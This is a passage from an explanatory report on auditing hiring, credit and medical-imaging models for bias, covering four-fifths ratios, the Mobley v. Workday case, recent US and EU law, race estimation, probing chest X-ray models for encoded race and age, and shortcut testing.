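The model fails clearly. If the 60 successful applicants had been chosen at random, a gap this large in either direction would have occurred about 3 times in 1,000. The size of the gap is much less certain, as the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 0.30 to 0.83.

With a quarter as many applicants, and 12 of 20 men and 3 of 10 women recommended, the ratio would still be 0.50, but drawing names from the hat would produce a gap at least this large about a quarter of the time. Small audits can also make a fair model look biased. If everyone in two groups of 20 has a 50% chance of selection, the ratio will fall below 0.80 in about 46% of audits by chance. In very large samples, even trivial gaps are statistically significant, so the ratio is more informative than a significance test.

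An auditor should therefore report the ratio with its confidence interval and work out the sample size in advance. The audit needs roughly 170 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true rates of 60% and 45%.

Combining results can hide a disparity altogether. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) mentions Stanford research in which a hiring tool could pass an audit in aggregate and still systematically screen out particular groups. For example, a tool might recommend 60% of white and 40% of Black applicants at one employer and the reverse at another of the same size. The combined rates would be equal, despite a 20-point gap at each employer.

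### Mobley v. Workday

The leading American case on AI hiring tools shows how hard these questions are in practice. Many employers use Workday's software to handle job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with anxiety and depression, says he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday since 2017 and that every application failed. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first version of his complaint in January 2024. According to the legal blog Law and the Workplace (2024), she found it unclear "what or whose specific use of the tools" Mobley was calling discriminatory.

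Mobley tried again, and his disparate-impact claims survived in July 2024. In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), the US District Court for the Northern District of California accepted the use of Workday's screening tools as the "specific employment practice", without requiring Mobley to name a feature. Workday objected that the tools vary between employers. Lin replied that rejections across so many employers and industries plausibly pointed to a common component. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after the application, which suggested that no person made the decision.

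The order also held that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers, because they had allegedly handed the job of rejecting candidates to its software. A company that sells spreadsheets would not be liable if an employer used one to filter out everyone over forty. Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination because Mobley had alleged no facts showing that Workday intended to discriminate, and awareness of a discriminatory effect would not be enough. But she found it plausible that the tools could infer Mobley's race and approximate age from his degree from Morehouse, a historically Black men's college, and his 1995 graduation date.

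In May 2025 Lin allowed other applicants aged forty and over to join the age claim. *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) treated the AI recommendation system as a "unified policy", so the parties could prove or disprove its effect on older applicants for the whole group at once. The decision was preliminary and used a lenient standard, and Workday could challenge it after the exchange of evidence.

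On 29 May 2026 a magistrate judge denied the plaintiffs access to Workday's own bias-testing data, according to the lawyers Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. Attorney-client privilege protected the data because Workday's attorneys had selected it and used the test results to give legal advice. The judge also declined to make Workday produce its customers' applicant data, because Workday had no legal right to demand that data from them. Some of those customers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday. Maatman and colleagues advise companies to run bias tests under their lawyers' direction, and Swisher expects many to do so. Fagan's condition that plaintiffs must have data for testing is therefore hard to meet.

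On 22 June 2026 Lin let claims under California's anti-discrimination law go ahead, because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its headquarters there. She also kept a disability claim alleging that the software screens people out using proxies for illness, such as medical leave or, according to Insurance Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), gaps in employment. The ruling doesn't establish that the software does this. Maatman, Brown and Underwood describe the dispute as being about whether an earlier order had permitted the new allegations (*California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*). Workday told HR Dive that the claims are false and that its technology looks only at job qualifications.

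The plaintiffs have since asked to represent nationwide classes of applicants. On 10 November 2026 Workday opposed that request and moved to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday argues that for most of those people there is no evidence that its AI scored them. It also says that the three disputed features come from two companies, that each customer decides whether to switch them on, and that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data contained no ages. The hearing is on 9 March 2027, and no court has yet decided whether the tools discriminate.

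Workday argues that the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature as from the nearly 500 that had not. This argument deserves some scepticism because the reports come from people who joined a lawsuit over being rejected, not from a random sample of applicants. A proper test would compare the rejection rates of older and younger applicants at both sets of employers, which requires every applicant's age and a record of who received a score.

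### Where the law stands in December 2026

The federal government has largely stopped enforcing disparate-impact law. Executive Order 14281, signed in April 2025, set a policy of eliminating disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" (quoted in Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation*, 2026). That September, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, announced it would end its disparate-impact investigations, according to a letter from Representative Bobby Scott to the agency's chair.

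On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) went further and concluded that Title VII's disparate-impact provisions are unconstitutional as the EEOC interprets them, including in the Uniform Guidelines. Mondaq reports that the department would presume selection procedures are job-related and hold employers liable only for those with "no plausible job-relatedness". Almost any cue that predicts performance would meet that standard. According to the law firm Husch Blackwell, former agency leaders replied that the Supreme Court has long treated the provisions as enforceable and that the opinion relies on a concurrence no other justice joined.

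The opinion guides federal agencies but doesn't bind courts. The provisions remain in Title VII, and private plaintiffs such as Mobley can still sue under them. The EEOC also plans to rescind its interpretive parts of the Uniform Guidelines, where the four-fifths rule appears. Its agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, effective January 2027, but the agency had not issued it when Ogletree Deakins described the plan. Auditors can still calculate the ratio, but they should check whether the four-fifths rule remains in effect before calling it the federal standard.

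Credit law has changed more definitely. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* explains that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau rewrote the regulation, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, so that it no longer recognises disparate impact from 21 July 2026. The NCLC, a consumer law group, reports a lawsuit in Washington seeking to overturn the change. Intentional discrimination remains illegal, including through a deliberately chosen proxy. Mondaq also warns lenders that they still face disparate-impact liability under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws. A mortgage model therefore needs a fuller audit than a credit card model used in a state without such a law.

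Some states and cities have moved the other way. Since 1 October 2026, Connecticut's SB 5 has barred employers from using their reliance on an automated tool as a defense against a discrimination claim, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). The state's human rights commission may consider anti-bias testing but doesn't have to. Further duties to tell applicants about the tools begin in October 2027.

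New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers who use automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit every year. The audit reports ratios like the one above by sex and by race or ethnicity, but has no pass mark. It also leaves out age and disability, so it would not have covered the claim joined by 15,000 people. Fines reach $1,500 per violation, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. But Mills reports that a state audit in December 2025 found the city's enforcement "ineffective".

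The EU's AI Act classes tools for hiring and judging creditworthiness as high-risk, and their developers will have to examine training data for bias. The EU has postponed this requirement to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The rules on direct and indirect discrimination apply in the meantime.

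### Finding out who belongs to which group

An auditor cannot calculate a ratio for women without knowing which applicants are women. Many organisations never ask, and some are not allowed to. Regulation B generally forbids US lenders to ask about race or sex, with exceptions for home loans and certain self-tests. EU data protection law restricts the use of data on ethnicity, health, religion and sexual orientation, though it treats age and sex as ordinary personal data. Large American employers report the race and sex of their employees to the EEOC, but those reports do not cover rejected applicants. In July 2026 the EEOC (2026) proposed abolishing these reports.

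US lenders and regulators often fill the gap by estimating race from surname and address. The usual method multiplies two figures from the census:

P(race | surname, place) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(place | race)

Suppose 60% of people with an applicant's surname are white and 40% are Black, and a Black American is four times as likely as a white American to live in the applicant's neighbourhood. The weights are 0.6 × 1 for white and 0.4 × 4 for Black, so the estimated probability that the applicant is Black is 1.6 / 2.2, or 73%. The formula assumes that surname and place of residence are unrelated among people of the same race.

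Errors in estimating applicants' race can hide a disparity. If 60% of 1,000 white applicants and 45% of 1,000 Black applicants are approved, the true ratio of approval rates is 0.75, which fails the four-fifths rule. If the method mislabels a random fifth of each group as the other, the measured rates become 57% and 48%, and the ratio rises to 0.84, which passes.

Errors that aren't random can exaggerate the disparity instead. Suppose the method labels all the white applicants correctly but mistakes 200 of the Black applicants for white because they live in mostly white areas. These 200 are richer, and 160 of them get loans. The other 800 Black applicants then have an approval rate of 36%, against 63% for everyone labelled white, and the ratio drops to 0.57.

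If the model itself responds to where people live, an auditor who infers race from addresses may mistake a link between scores and neighbourhood for a link between scores and race. Asking applicants directly, with a third party holding the answers, is better, although those who agree to answer may differ from those who refuse. For disability there is no credible equivalent of the surname method, and inferring it from employment gaps would repeat what the Workday plaintiffs complain of. New York's bias audits may not use inferred demographics.

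In the EU, Article 10(5) of the 2024 text of the AI Act lets developers of high-risk systems use sensitive data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also restrict access, keep the data from other parties, record why they needed it and delete it once they have corrected the bias. The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would have extended the permission to other AI systems and to organisations that use AI systems but don't develop them, so auditors should work from the amended text.

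### What each level of access allows

| Access to the model | What the auditor can test | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Records of past decisions | Selection rates, error rates, and whether scores predict the outcome within each group | Which details of an input changed a decision |
| Permission to submit new inputs | Reliance on any detail the auditor can alter, through matched-input tests | Cues that no one has thought to alter |
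| Internal features | Encoding, with probes, and whether changing a feature changes the output | Whether a model without the cue would do as well |
| Right to retrain | Whether the model works without the cue, or finds a substitute for it | Which cues are legitimate |

With only the outputs, as in the first two rows, an auditor can measure a disparity and sometimes trace it to a named detail such as a women's college. To investigate a tacit cue, the auditor usually needs internal features as well, because someone who can't describe a cue doesn't know what to alter in the input. Retraining matters most for the less discriminatory alternative, but it can also reveal substitution, as it did with the knee models of Hill and colleagues.

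If each employer configures the vendor's tool, the auditor needs the version and settings that the employer used, not just the standard model, and a log of which applicants the tool scored and what the employer then did. The contract should also settle who will own the results and whether the organisation's lawyers can keep them confidential before any testing starts.

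## Medicine: finding out what a scan tells a model about the patient

An auditor with access to a diagnostic model's internal features can measure what the model encodes about patients. Chest X-rays are a good place to learn the method because two large public collections, MIMIC-CXR from Boston and CheXpert from Stanford, include patients' race, sex and age. Several research groups have run the same test on these collections and disagreed about what the results mean.

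### Training a probe

A typical chest X-ray model has two parts. A long series of layers turns the image into a list of numbers, and a final layer turns the list into a probability for each disease. In DenseNet-121, a network design common in these studies, the list has 1,024 numbers. To find out whether such a model encodes sex, the auditor takes these steps:

1. Freeze the model, so that none of its weights can change.
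2. Run every X-ray through it and save the 1,024 features with the patient's recorded sex.
3. Divide the patients into a training group and a test group, keeping all of one person's X-rays together.
4. Train a new final layer, the probe, to predict sex from the training group's features.
5. Calculate the probe's AUROC on the test group.

The probe usually has the form

P(female | h) = σ(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₁₀₂₄h₁₀₂₄ + b)

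where h₁ to h₁₀₂₄ are the features and training sets only the weights w and the constant b. Without the freezing, training would also change the features, and the auditor would learn what the model could be taught about sex instead of what it already encodes. Step 3 stops the probe from scoring well by recognising individual people.

The auditor then needs to compare the AUROC with chance, which should give 0.5. To check this baseline, the auditor can shuffle the sex labels among the patients and repeat the procedure. If the probe still beats 0.5, the test has a fault, such as the same patient appearing in both groups.

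Training a separate model to predict the attribute from the scans gives a rough estimate of how much information about it they contain. If the separate model and the probe both score near 0.5, the probe's failure is weak evidence about the audited model, since the scans may contain nothing to encode. If the separate model scores 0.97 and the probe scores 0.60, the audited model has either discarded most of the information or stored it in a form the probe can't recover.

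The last comparison is with a network never trained on the medical task, such as one trained on everyday photographs or one with random weights. If a probe predicts the attribute just as well from that network's features, learning to diagnose disease can't be what made the attribute readable.

### Reading race from scans

Gichoya, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2022) trained networks directly on patients' self-reported race. The table gives their AUROCs for identifying Black patients.

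| Type of scan | Patients from the training dataset | Patients from other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 0.94 to 0.99 | 0.96 to 0.98 |
| Chest CT | 0.96 | 0.87 and 0.90 |
| Neck X-ray | 0.92 | Not tested |
| Mammogram | 0.81 | Not tested |

Radiologists generally believe they can't tell a patient's race from medical images. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* tested this by asking three chest radiologists, each with over ten years' experience, to guess the sex, age and race of patients from 480 X-rays. The study compared their guesses with the predictions of a probe on a frozen model and reports that the model encoded this information "beyond human levels".

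To find an explanation, Gichoya and colleagues then tried to predict race from patients' records without the images. Body-mass index gave an AUROC of 0.55, breast density and age together gave 0.61, and disease labels gave at most 0.61. Age, sex, disease and body build combined reached only 0.65. They also tested the networks with suspected cues removed. Among patients with no recorded disease, the networks still identified Black patients with an AUROC of 0.95. When the researchers dimmed the brightest pixels, which include bone, the AUROC was 0.96 on MIMIC-CXR.

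None of the recorded variables can therefore be the main explanation. Anatomy could still be, because body-mass index is a single number and a network can respond to the shape of every rib. Gichoya and colleagues accept that a combination of anatomical features could be partly responsible. Disease may also matter more than most of their controls suggest, because a model trained on data in which the racial groups had equal rates of disease reached an AUROC of only 0.75. Balancing a dataset often means discarding images, which could account for some of the drop.

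Corrupting the images did not isolate the cue either. A low-pass filter keeps broad shapes and removes fine detail, and networks trained on such images did well until the blurring was severe. A high-pass filter does the reverse, and networks trained on those images still did well when the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that they were looking at an X-ray. The AUROC stayed above 0.95 at a resolution of 160 × 160 pixels and was better than chance even at 4 × 4. Random noise cut it to between 0.74 and 0.80, and blurring to between 0.64 and 0.72. In *Reading Race*, an earlier version of the study, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) report adding the noise and blur only to the test images, so some of that loss may have come from testing the networks on a kind of image that was not in their training data.

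The earlier version also divides each X-ray into a three-by-three grid. Blacking out any one square left the AUROC for distinguishing white patients from others at 0.90 or 0.91. Using only one square gave 0.87 or 0.88 in the top row, about 0.81 in the middle row and between 0.60 and 0.75 in the bottom row. An auditor can paint over a metal token, but covering any one of these squares would not remove the information about race.

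### Grey levels and camera position

Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, counted the pixels at every shade of grey in each of 298,827 X-rays, ignoring where those pixels were. Decision trees using only these counts distinguished Black patients from everyone else with a reported AUROC of 0.772.

That headline figure is uncertain because the trees' accuracy and AUROC may be swapped. On the same data, the paper lists an accuracy of 68.5% and an AUROC of 0.772 for the trees, but 77.0% and 0.684 for a small neural network. The basic finding holds even if the figures were swapped, since the trees reached 0.704 on all the data and 0.741 at the best single centre when distinguishing Black from white patients.

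Burns and colleagues also checked whether equipment or body weight explained the result. On images from one scanner model, with patients separated into four weight classes, the trees still reached 0.65 to 0.67. Networks given the whole image scored 0.99, even when the researchers held the scanner model, voltage and exposure fixed. Grey levels therefore account for at most part of the signal.

Another part of the information about race comes from how staff take the X-ray, as Lotter (2024) found in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, identify view position, the direction in which the beam passes through the patient, as a major contributor. The beam normally passes from back to front if the patient can stand, from front to back if the patient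 is in bed, and sideways for a lateral view. If staff X-ray one racial group in bed more often than another, the view carries information about race.

Gichoya and colleagues had argued that the hospitals behind MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert presumably imaged patients in the same way regardless of race. Lotter's result makes that harder to assume. It also matters for the outside standard, because a difference in the lungs may be relevant to a lung diagnosis, whereas the patient's position is at best indirect evidence. People X-rayed in bed are often sicker, but a model that uses position is relying on the staff's decision to X-ray them there.

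### What diagnostic models encode

A network trained to recognise race can show that a scan contains information about race, but not whether a model trained to find disease retains it. To test whether a disease model does, Banerjee and colleagues froze one trained on MIMIC-CXR and fitted a probe to predict race from its features. The probe's AUROC was 0.80 for Asian patients, 0.86 for Black patients and 0.84 for white patients. They concluded that diagnostic models are likely to learn cues related to race and use them in their decisions.

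Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, added the comparison that this argument lacked. They fitted the same kind of probe to four versions of DenseNet-121, using CheXpert:

| Network whose features the probe reads | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to find disease in all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
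| Trained to find disease in white patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Trained on everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Random weights, no training | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

Probes predicted race as well from the features of the network trained on photographs, without any X-rays, as from those of the disease models. They even did fairly well on a network with random weights. This is probably because general-purpose features for edges, textures and brightness are enough to separate the groups once a probe learns how to weight them. An auditor who reported only the 0.78 in the first row would give the impression that the model had learned about race by being trained to diagnose disease.

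A network that Glocker and colleagues trained on disease, race and sex together predicted race much better than the diagnostic models did, by about 0.17 on average, so the diagnostic models had kept much less information about race than the X-rays contained. The researchers also examined the features without a probe, using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the features vary most. In the network trained on all three tasks, sex dominated the first direction, and race appeared mainly in the third and fourth. In the disease-only network, disease dominated the first direction and the plots showed no obvious grouping by race or sex, although statistical tests detected racial differences in the second direction.

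These results don't rule out the problem in other diagnostic models. In *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* (2023), Glocker's team later studied a chest X-ray foundation model, a large general-purpose network that developers adapt to many tasks. According to Sutariya and Petersen, the differences between racial groups were more pronounced in this model than in one built only for diagnosis.

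Later measurements vary widely. Sutariya and Petersen obtained only 0.64 from a diagnostic model on MIMIC-CXR and 0.62 on CheXpert. They used only frontal views, kept one image per patient, and randomly rotated and flipped the training images. Their test also covered Hispanic patients, so the figures aren't strictly comparable with the earlier ones. *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) probed six networks not previously exposed to MIMIC-CXR. The AUROC for separating Black from white patients averaged 0.83 and ranged from 0.71 to 0.90. Only one of the six had been trained specifically on chest X-rays, which supports the point about photographs.

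*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* reports that probes recovered demographic attributes from models for eye and skin disease as well as from chest X-ray models.

### Insurance type from a normal X-ray

Besides race and sex, which are obvious things to test for, a scan may also carry information about a patient's circumstances. In *Algorithms Trained on Normal Chest X-rays Can Predict Health Insurance Types*, Chen, Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell publicly insured Americans from privately insured ones, treating insurance as a strong proxy for socioeconomic status.

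Chen and colleagues used only frontal X-rays with no recorded abnormality and no tubes or other devices. They also excluded patients aged 65 and over, because public insurance covers people of that age automatically. That left 36,255 images from MIMIC-CXR and 6,261 from CheXpert. The best of three network designs reached an AUROC of 0.70 on MIMIC-CXR and 0.68 on CheXpert. When they assigned the insurance labels at random, all three designs scored between 0.48 and 0.51.

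The networks might have been inferring insurance from age, race and sex, so the researchers trained five conventional models on those three attributes alone. The best reached 0.59. They also trained the networks on white patients only. The best result barely changed on MIMIC-CXR (0.695) and fell to 0.654 on CheXpert, where only about 2,500 training images remained.

Race is therefore unlikely to be the main explanation. The check on age is weaker, because the researchers sorted ages into three broad bands, and a network may be able to estimate age more precisely from the image. Even with those bands, the demographic model's improvement over chance is nearly half that of the best network. The public group also included people under 65 on Medicare, who generally qualify through disability or serious illness, so some of the signal may reflect their health rather than their income.

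The signal was spread across the image, as it was for race. One of the networks had an AUROC of 0.668 on whole X-rays from MIMIC-CXR. Blacking out one square of a three-by-three grid lowered the AUROC to 0.651 at worst. With only one square visible, it ranged from 0.592 at the bottom right to 0.638 at the top left.

Chen and colleagues suggest that stress, nutrition and access to care leave faint traces in the body, though they accept that positioning, exposure and equipment could also produce the signal. They support the bodily explanation by pointing out that the signal was strongest in MIMIC-CXR, which comes from a single hospital. But they also had nearly six times as many images from that hospital, which could also explain the stronger signal. Their selection included both front-to-back and back-to-front views, so differences in who was X-rayed in bed could have contributed. It would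 be useful to repeat the experiment within one view, one ward and one scanner.

Chen and colleagues trained their networks to predict insurance type, so the 0.70 shows that normal X-rays contain information about it. They did not show that a diagnostic model encodes this information or that the information biases a diagnosis.

### Hospitals and scanners

The worry about hidden cues in scans began with models that detected where an image came from, rather than anything about the patient's identity. Besides the pneumonia model that recognised hospitals, *AI pitfalls and what not to do* describes COVID-19 models that had learned to recognise an image's source institution instead of the signs of disease.

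Such a shortcut can also look like racial encoding. Suppose two hospitals each supply 1,000 X-rays, and 80% of the patients at one are Black and 20% at the other, with everyone else white. A model that encodes nothing except the hospital would let a probe predict race with an AUROC of 0.80:

0.8 × 0.8 + ½ × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.80

The first term is the chance that a random Black patient comes from the first hospital and a random white patient from the second. The other term counts pairs from the same hospital, which the probe can order only by chance, so its AUROC within either hospital would be 0.5.

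An auditor should therefore probe for hospital, scanner and view position as well as race, then repeat the race probe within each of those categories. Later work shows that these categories may explain only part of the race signal. Gichoya and colleagues found that models could still detect race when trained on images from one hospital location or one type of equipment, so the hospital can't explain all of it. Lotter's finding about how staff take X-rays means that even images from a single hospital can contain a technical cue to race.

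### How a probe can mislead

A strong probe can find information that the model doesn't use. Suppose a model adds two features, h₁ and h₂, to get a disease score, and h₁ − h₂ is positive for women and negative for men. A probe would identify sex perfectly from h₁ − h₂, but a woman with features (3, 1) and a man with features (1, 3) would both get a disease score of 4 and the same diagnosis. Glocker and colleagues make the same point with colours and shapes.

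Kim and colleagues found a similar result in real features. A probe predicted sex from the features with an AUROC of 0.942, but removing the part of the features linearly related to sex lowered the AUROC for disease prediction by less than 0.001. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* likewise treats how strongly a model encodes an attribute and how fair the model is as separate quantities.

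Conversely, a weak probe can miss information that is present. Glocker and colleagues liken their probe to a diagnostic test with 100% sensitivity, meaning that it never misses information the model uses, but this holds only for information in a form the probe can read. After Kim and colleagues removed the linear traces of sex and race from a model's features, a small neural network still recovered sex with an AUROC of 0.97 and race with 0.91. An auditor who tried only a linear probe on those features could wrongly conclude that the information was gone.

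Too little data can have the same effect. Gichoya and colleagues discuss an earlier study whose network scored only 0.66 at predicting race from the X-rays of 1,296 patients. Its researchers had trained the network on other datasets and then adjusted only the final layers. Gichoya and colleagues suspect that this transfer between datasets lowered the score.

Probe results also depend on the layer. Pal, Chellappa and Umair (2025), in *Encoding of Demographic and Anatomical Information*, studied models that detect severe thickening of the heart's main pumping chamber. They estimated the mutual information between each layer's features and the patient's age and sex. It rose gradually in one design, but in another it stayed low through the middle layers and rose sharply at the end, so a probe on a middle layer could have missed most of it. Information about sex could also fade in later layers.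 Doctors use different thresholds for men and women to diagnose this condition, so a model might use sex early on to adjust its measure of the heart and then pass on only the adjusted measure. Sex would have affected the diagnosis but might be hard to read from the final features.

Even a well-chosen probe can test only for attributes that someone has listed and recorded. Gichoya and colleagues left out Native American patients because there were too few of them, and Hispanic patients because the datasets recorded them inconsistently. An auditor of a chest X-ray model would probably not have thought of insurance type, and could not have tested for it on CheXpert until a later release added the data. Principal component analysis helps somewhat, because it lets the auditor find the largest differences between patients' features before naming them. But the auditor still needs records to work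 out what those differences mean, and a small but influential cue may not be among the largest differences.

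## Medicine: testing whether the diagnosis depends on it

A probe can show that a chest X-ray model encodes a patient's age, but the diagnosis may not depend on it. To test this directly, an auditor would have to change the patient's apparent age without changing the signs of disease, which is hard when age shows throughout the X-ray. The auditor can instead make many versions of the model that encode age to different degrees, and check whether the versions that encode it more strongly also treat old and young patients more unequally.

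Alexander Brown and colleagues, most of them at Google, introduced this method in 2023 in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*. They chose age because it is a difficult case. Many diseases become more common with age, so a model may be right to respond to it. They call an effect of age a shortcut only if it makes the model less fair without considerably improving its performance, and they leave users to decide what "considerably" means. A shortcut is usually defined as a pattern that fails outside the training data. Their definition can be checked on one dataset, but the auditor must first choose a measure of fairness and a minimum performance.

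### How shortcut testing works

The researchers start with an ordinary diagnostic network and add a second output, which predicts age from the same features as the diagnosis. At each training step, the weights in the layers that serve both outputs then change by

−step size × (rate of change of diagnosis error + k × rate of change of age error)

With k at zero, the age output has no effect on the features. A positive k trains the shared layers to make age easier to read, and a negative k trains them to hide it. Brown and colleagues used 25 values of k between −0.1 and 0.1 and trained five networks at each value from different random starting points, which gave them 125 models per experiment. The rest of the test has four steps:

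1. Freeze each model's shared layers and fit a probe that predicts age. Its average error in years measures encoding, and a larger error means weaker encoding.
2. Measure how much the model's mistakes vary with age.
3. Drop the models that diagnose too poorly to be useful. In the main experiment, this meant an AUROC below 0.8.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the probe's error and the unfairness across the remaining models.

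For step 2, they used a measure called separation. They fitted one curve showing how the chance of a positive call changes with age among patients who have the disease, and another for patients who don't. Separation is the average steepness of the two curves, ignoring their direction. A value of 0 means neither error rate rises or falls steadily with age, and 0.01 corresponds to a difference of about 10.5% per decade of life.

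The test needs models that differ widely in how strongly they encode age. On the dataset used, guessing the average age for everyone gave an error of 13.6 years, and a network trained only to predict age had an error of 6.4 years. The probe on an ordinary diagnostic model had an error of 11.9 years. Changing k produced models whose probe errors covered most of the range between 6.4 and 13.6 years.

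Brown and colleagues also tried the method on artificial data where they knew the answer. They added a red or green square to pictures of handwritten digits and varied how strongly its colour correlated with the correct label. The test detected a shortcut in all 50 trials when the correlation was strong and gave 3 false alarms in 50 when it was weak, about the rate its significance level allows.

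### Age and fluid around the lungs

The main experiment used X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and models that detect pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. Patients with an effusion were on average only 3.1 years older than those without. The researchers widened this gap in a biased version of the training data by preferentially dropping older patients without an effusion and younger patients with one. They also made a balanced version in which the two groups had nearly the same average age.

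| Training data | Age gap | AUROC of ordinary model | Separation of ordinary model | Correlation between age error and separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.1 years | 0.882 | 0.011 | −0.224 |
| Biased | 11.2 years | 0.901 | 0.040 | −0.668 |
| Balanced | 0.1 years | 0.883 | 0.002 | 0.116 (not significant) |

The probe's error falls as encoding gets stronger, so a negative correlation means that the models encoding more age information were less fair. The test found a weak shortcut in the original data, a strong one in the biased data and none in the balanced data. The biased models had a higher AUROC on test data with the same artificial age gap, but they did worse on the other two versions.

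Measuring only how much age information the models encoded would not have revealed this. Among models whose probes predicted age with an error of 8.5 to 9.5 years, those trained on balanced data had an average separation of 0.0016, a disparity of about 1.6% over a decade of age. Those trained on biased data averaged 0.0384, or about 47% over a decade.

The likely reason is that the training data determines what the final layer does with the age information. If an effusion looks the same at every age, the best prediction combines two terms:

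log-odds of effusion = evidence from the lungs + log-odds of effusion at that age

Suppose 20% of older patients and 5% of younger patients in the training data have an effusion. The odds are 0.25 and 0.053, and their natural logarithms differ by 1.56, so the best model adds 1.56 more to an older patient's score, whatever the lungs look like. If the rate is 10% in both groups, the model adds the same amount to everyone's score, and training doesn't push the final layer to use age, although the features can still reveal it.

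This also shows a weakness in using separation as the measure of fairness. If effusions are four times as common among a hospital's older patients, raising their scores is statistically sound, but it also produces more false positives among healthy older patients. Shortcut testing would detect the link between encoding age and unfairness, but someone would still have to decide whether the gain in accuracy justifies the extra false positives.

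Hiding an attribute can make a model less fair. When Brown and colleagues trained models on the original data to detect any abnormality, the models that encoded age more strongly were fairer. They suggest these models had been making too little use of age. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, they found no such relationship in the original data.

### An enlarged heart and acne

They then tested for reliance on race in models that detect cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, in the CheXpert X-rays from Stanford. The label was more common among Black patients (19.8%) than white patients (11.5%), so a model could lower its training error by using race. The correlation between the encoding of race and unfairness was 0.469. It is positive this time because they measured encoding by the probe's AUROC, which rises as encoding gets stronger. Some of the models were fairer than the ordinary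 one and just as accurate, so using race did not improve accuracy. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* also links encoding to fairness gaps, in a much larger set of models.

The result for acne was different. The researchers trained a model on 12,027 cases from online skin clinics in California and Hawaii, where patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the others. The model encoded age strongly and missed acne much more often in older patients. Its separation was between 0.058 and 0.076, worse than the biased effusion model's. Yet the correlation between age error and separation was only −0.177 and not significant (p = 0.07).

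Brown and colleagues conclude that a shortcut is probably not the main cause. Other possible causes include acne looking different in older people, and poorer diagnoses or photographs. But the evidence against a shortcut is fairly weak. The original effusion data gave −0.224 (p = 0.016), which isn't very different, and many of the intermediate values of k barely changed how strongly the acne models encoded age.

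Shortcut testing indicates whether a shortcut is present but doesn't measure its size. It also tests a training procedure more than a finished model, because every version is newly trained. An auditor without the right to retrain a vendor's model can't use the method.

Kim and colleagues' method, which removes an attribute's linear traces, takes less work because it needs only the frozen features. Removing the traces of race lowered the AUROC for disease prediction by 0.0015 on average, while removing those of heart failure lowered it by 0.018. The gap in AUROC between the best and worst racial groups barely changed, from 0.071 to 0.070. This suggests that the models relied little on linear traces of race to rank patients, but a cue can affect diagnoses without changing the ranking much.

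### Ranking and thresholds

A diagnostic model can treat two groups differently in two ways. It may be worse at ranking sick patients above healthy ones in one group, which lowers that group's AUROC. Or it may rank patients equally well in both groups but give one group higher scores overall, so more of that group's patients cross a shared threshold.

Suppose the scores in each group follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is 1:

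| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of healthy patients | 0 | 0.5 |
| Average score of sick patients | 2 | 2.5 |
| AUROC | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| False positive rate | 16% | 31% |
| Sensitivity (share of sick patients the model detects) | 84% | 93% |

Healthy people in group B get almost twice as many false alarms, while sick people in group A are more likely to go undetected. A threshold of 1.5 for group B would make both rates equal across the groups. If the groups are the same size, the overall AUROC is 0.915, and removing the shift would raise it only to 0.921. An auditor who looked only for a change in AUROC could easily overlook a cue with this effect.

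The best-known finding of racial differences in chest X-ray models came from comparing error rates with the same threshold for every group. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, studied models that decide whether an X-ray shows no disease. A false positive is then a sick patient labelled healthy, so they measured underdiagnosis by the false positive rate. In the MIMIC-CXR data from Boston, the rate was higher for women, Black and Hispanic patients, people under 20 and people on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. It was often higher still for people in two of these groups, such as Hispanic women. In the NIH data, men and patients over 80 had the highest rates, although the over-80 group was very small.

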